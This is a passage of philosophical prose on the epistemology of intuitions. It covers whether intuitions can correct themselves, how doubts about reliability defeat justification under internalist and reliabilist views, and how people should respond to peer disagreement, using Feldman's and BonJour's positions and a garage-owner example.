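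A source's ability to support its own reliability is a doubtful advantage, because a crystal ball's readings could do the same. It matters more whether a source can count against itself. A walker who misjudges the height of a tower from a distance can correct herself by looking again up close. She relies on sight both times, but the second look can still contradict the first. Intuitions can also conflict with each other. Set theorists gave up the naive comprehension axiom because it led to a contradiction by steps that each seemed obvious, and the student's lottery ticket produces conflicting intuitions about knowledge. People can therefore learn something by testing intuitions against each other, though they cannot discover a mistake that affects all of them alike.

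### What defeats an intuition

There are two arguments from unreliability. The first is that intuitions are in fact unreliable and therefore do not justify beliefs. Reliabilists accept this inference, but internalists reject it because of cases like Vicki's. The second is that we have reason to *think* intuitions are unreliable. Internalists and externalists usually agree that such a reason, if unanswered, defeats the justification an intuition would otherwise provide.

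| Is the reader's ability reliable? | Does she have reason to doubt it? | Internalist | Reliabilist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Justified | Justified |
| No | No | Justified | Not justified |
| Yes | Yes, but the reason is misleading | Not justified | Usually, not justified |
| No | Yes | Not justified | Not justified |

Suppose that in 2002 a lecturer reads in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* that most of the East Asian students said that Bob knows what Jill drives. She has no reason to distrust the study, so on either view she should become less confident that Bob doesn't know. Years later, she reads about the failed replications. They remove her reason for doubt, so she can be as confident as before.

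The two sides also differ over how someone should respond to learning that another person has the opposite intuition. Richard Feldman compares this with a case where two honest people with equally good eyesight look from similar positions, and one seems to see something that the other doesn't. He thinks both should withhold judgement once they have told each other what they see. An internalist can say the same about the philosopher and the lay reader who disagree over Katie. BonJour accepts that people with conflicting intuitions should sometimes suspend judgement or become less confident.

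People whose intuitions conflict first have to make sure that they really disagree. Someone may lack an intuition because he has not understood the story, just as he may fail to see a well-camouflaged animal in plain view. Beyond a certain point, disagreement is evidence of misunderstanding. If someone denied that two and two make four, it would make more sense to doubt that he was using the words in their usual sense than to doubt arithmetic.

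For an externalist, one person can be in a better position than another even if everything seems the same to both. The garage owner has the impression that his employee doesn't know the fuel pump has failed, while a customer who has heard the employee explain the fault has the impression that she does. Suppose each regards the other as an honest and sensible judge, and neither is aware of the owner's prejudice. An internalist has to give them the same advice, so if the owner should suspend judgement, the customer should too, even though the customer is right. An externalist can say that the customer's verdict came from a real ability and the owner's did not, and some externalists would add that only the owner ought to change his mind. That assessment may be correct, but neither person can act on it, because each thinks the other has made the mistake.
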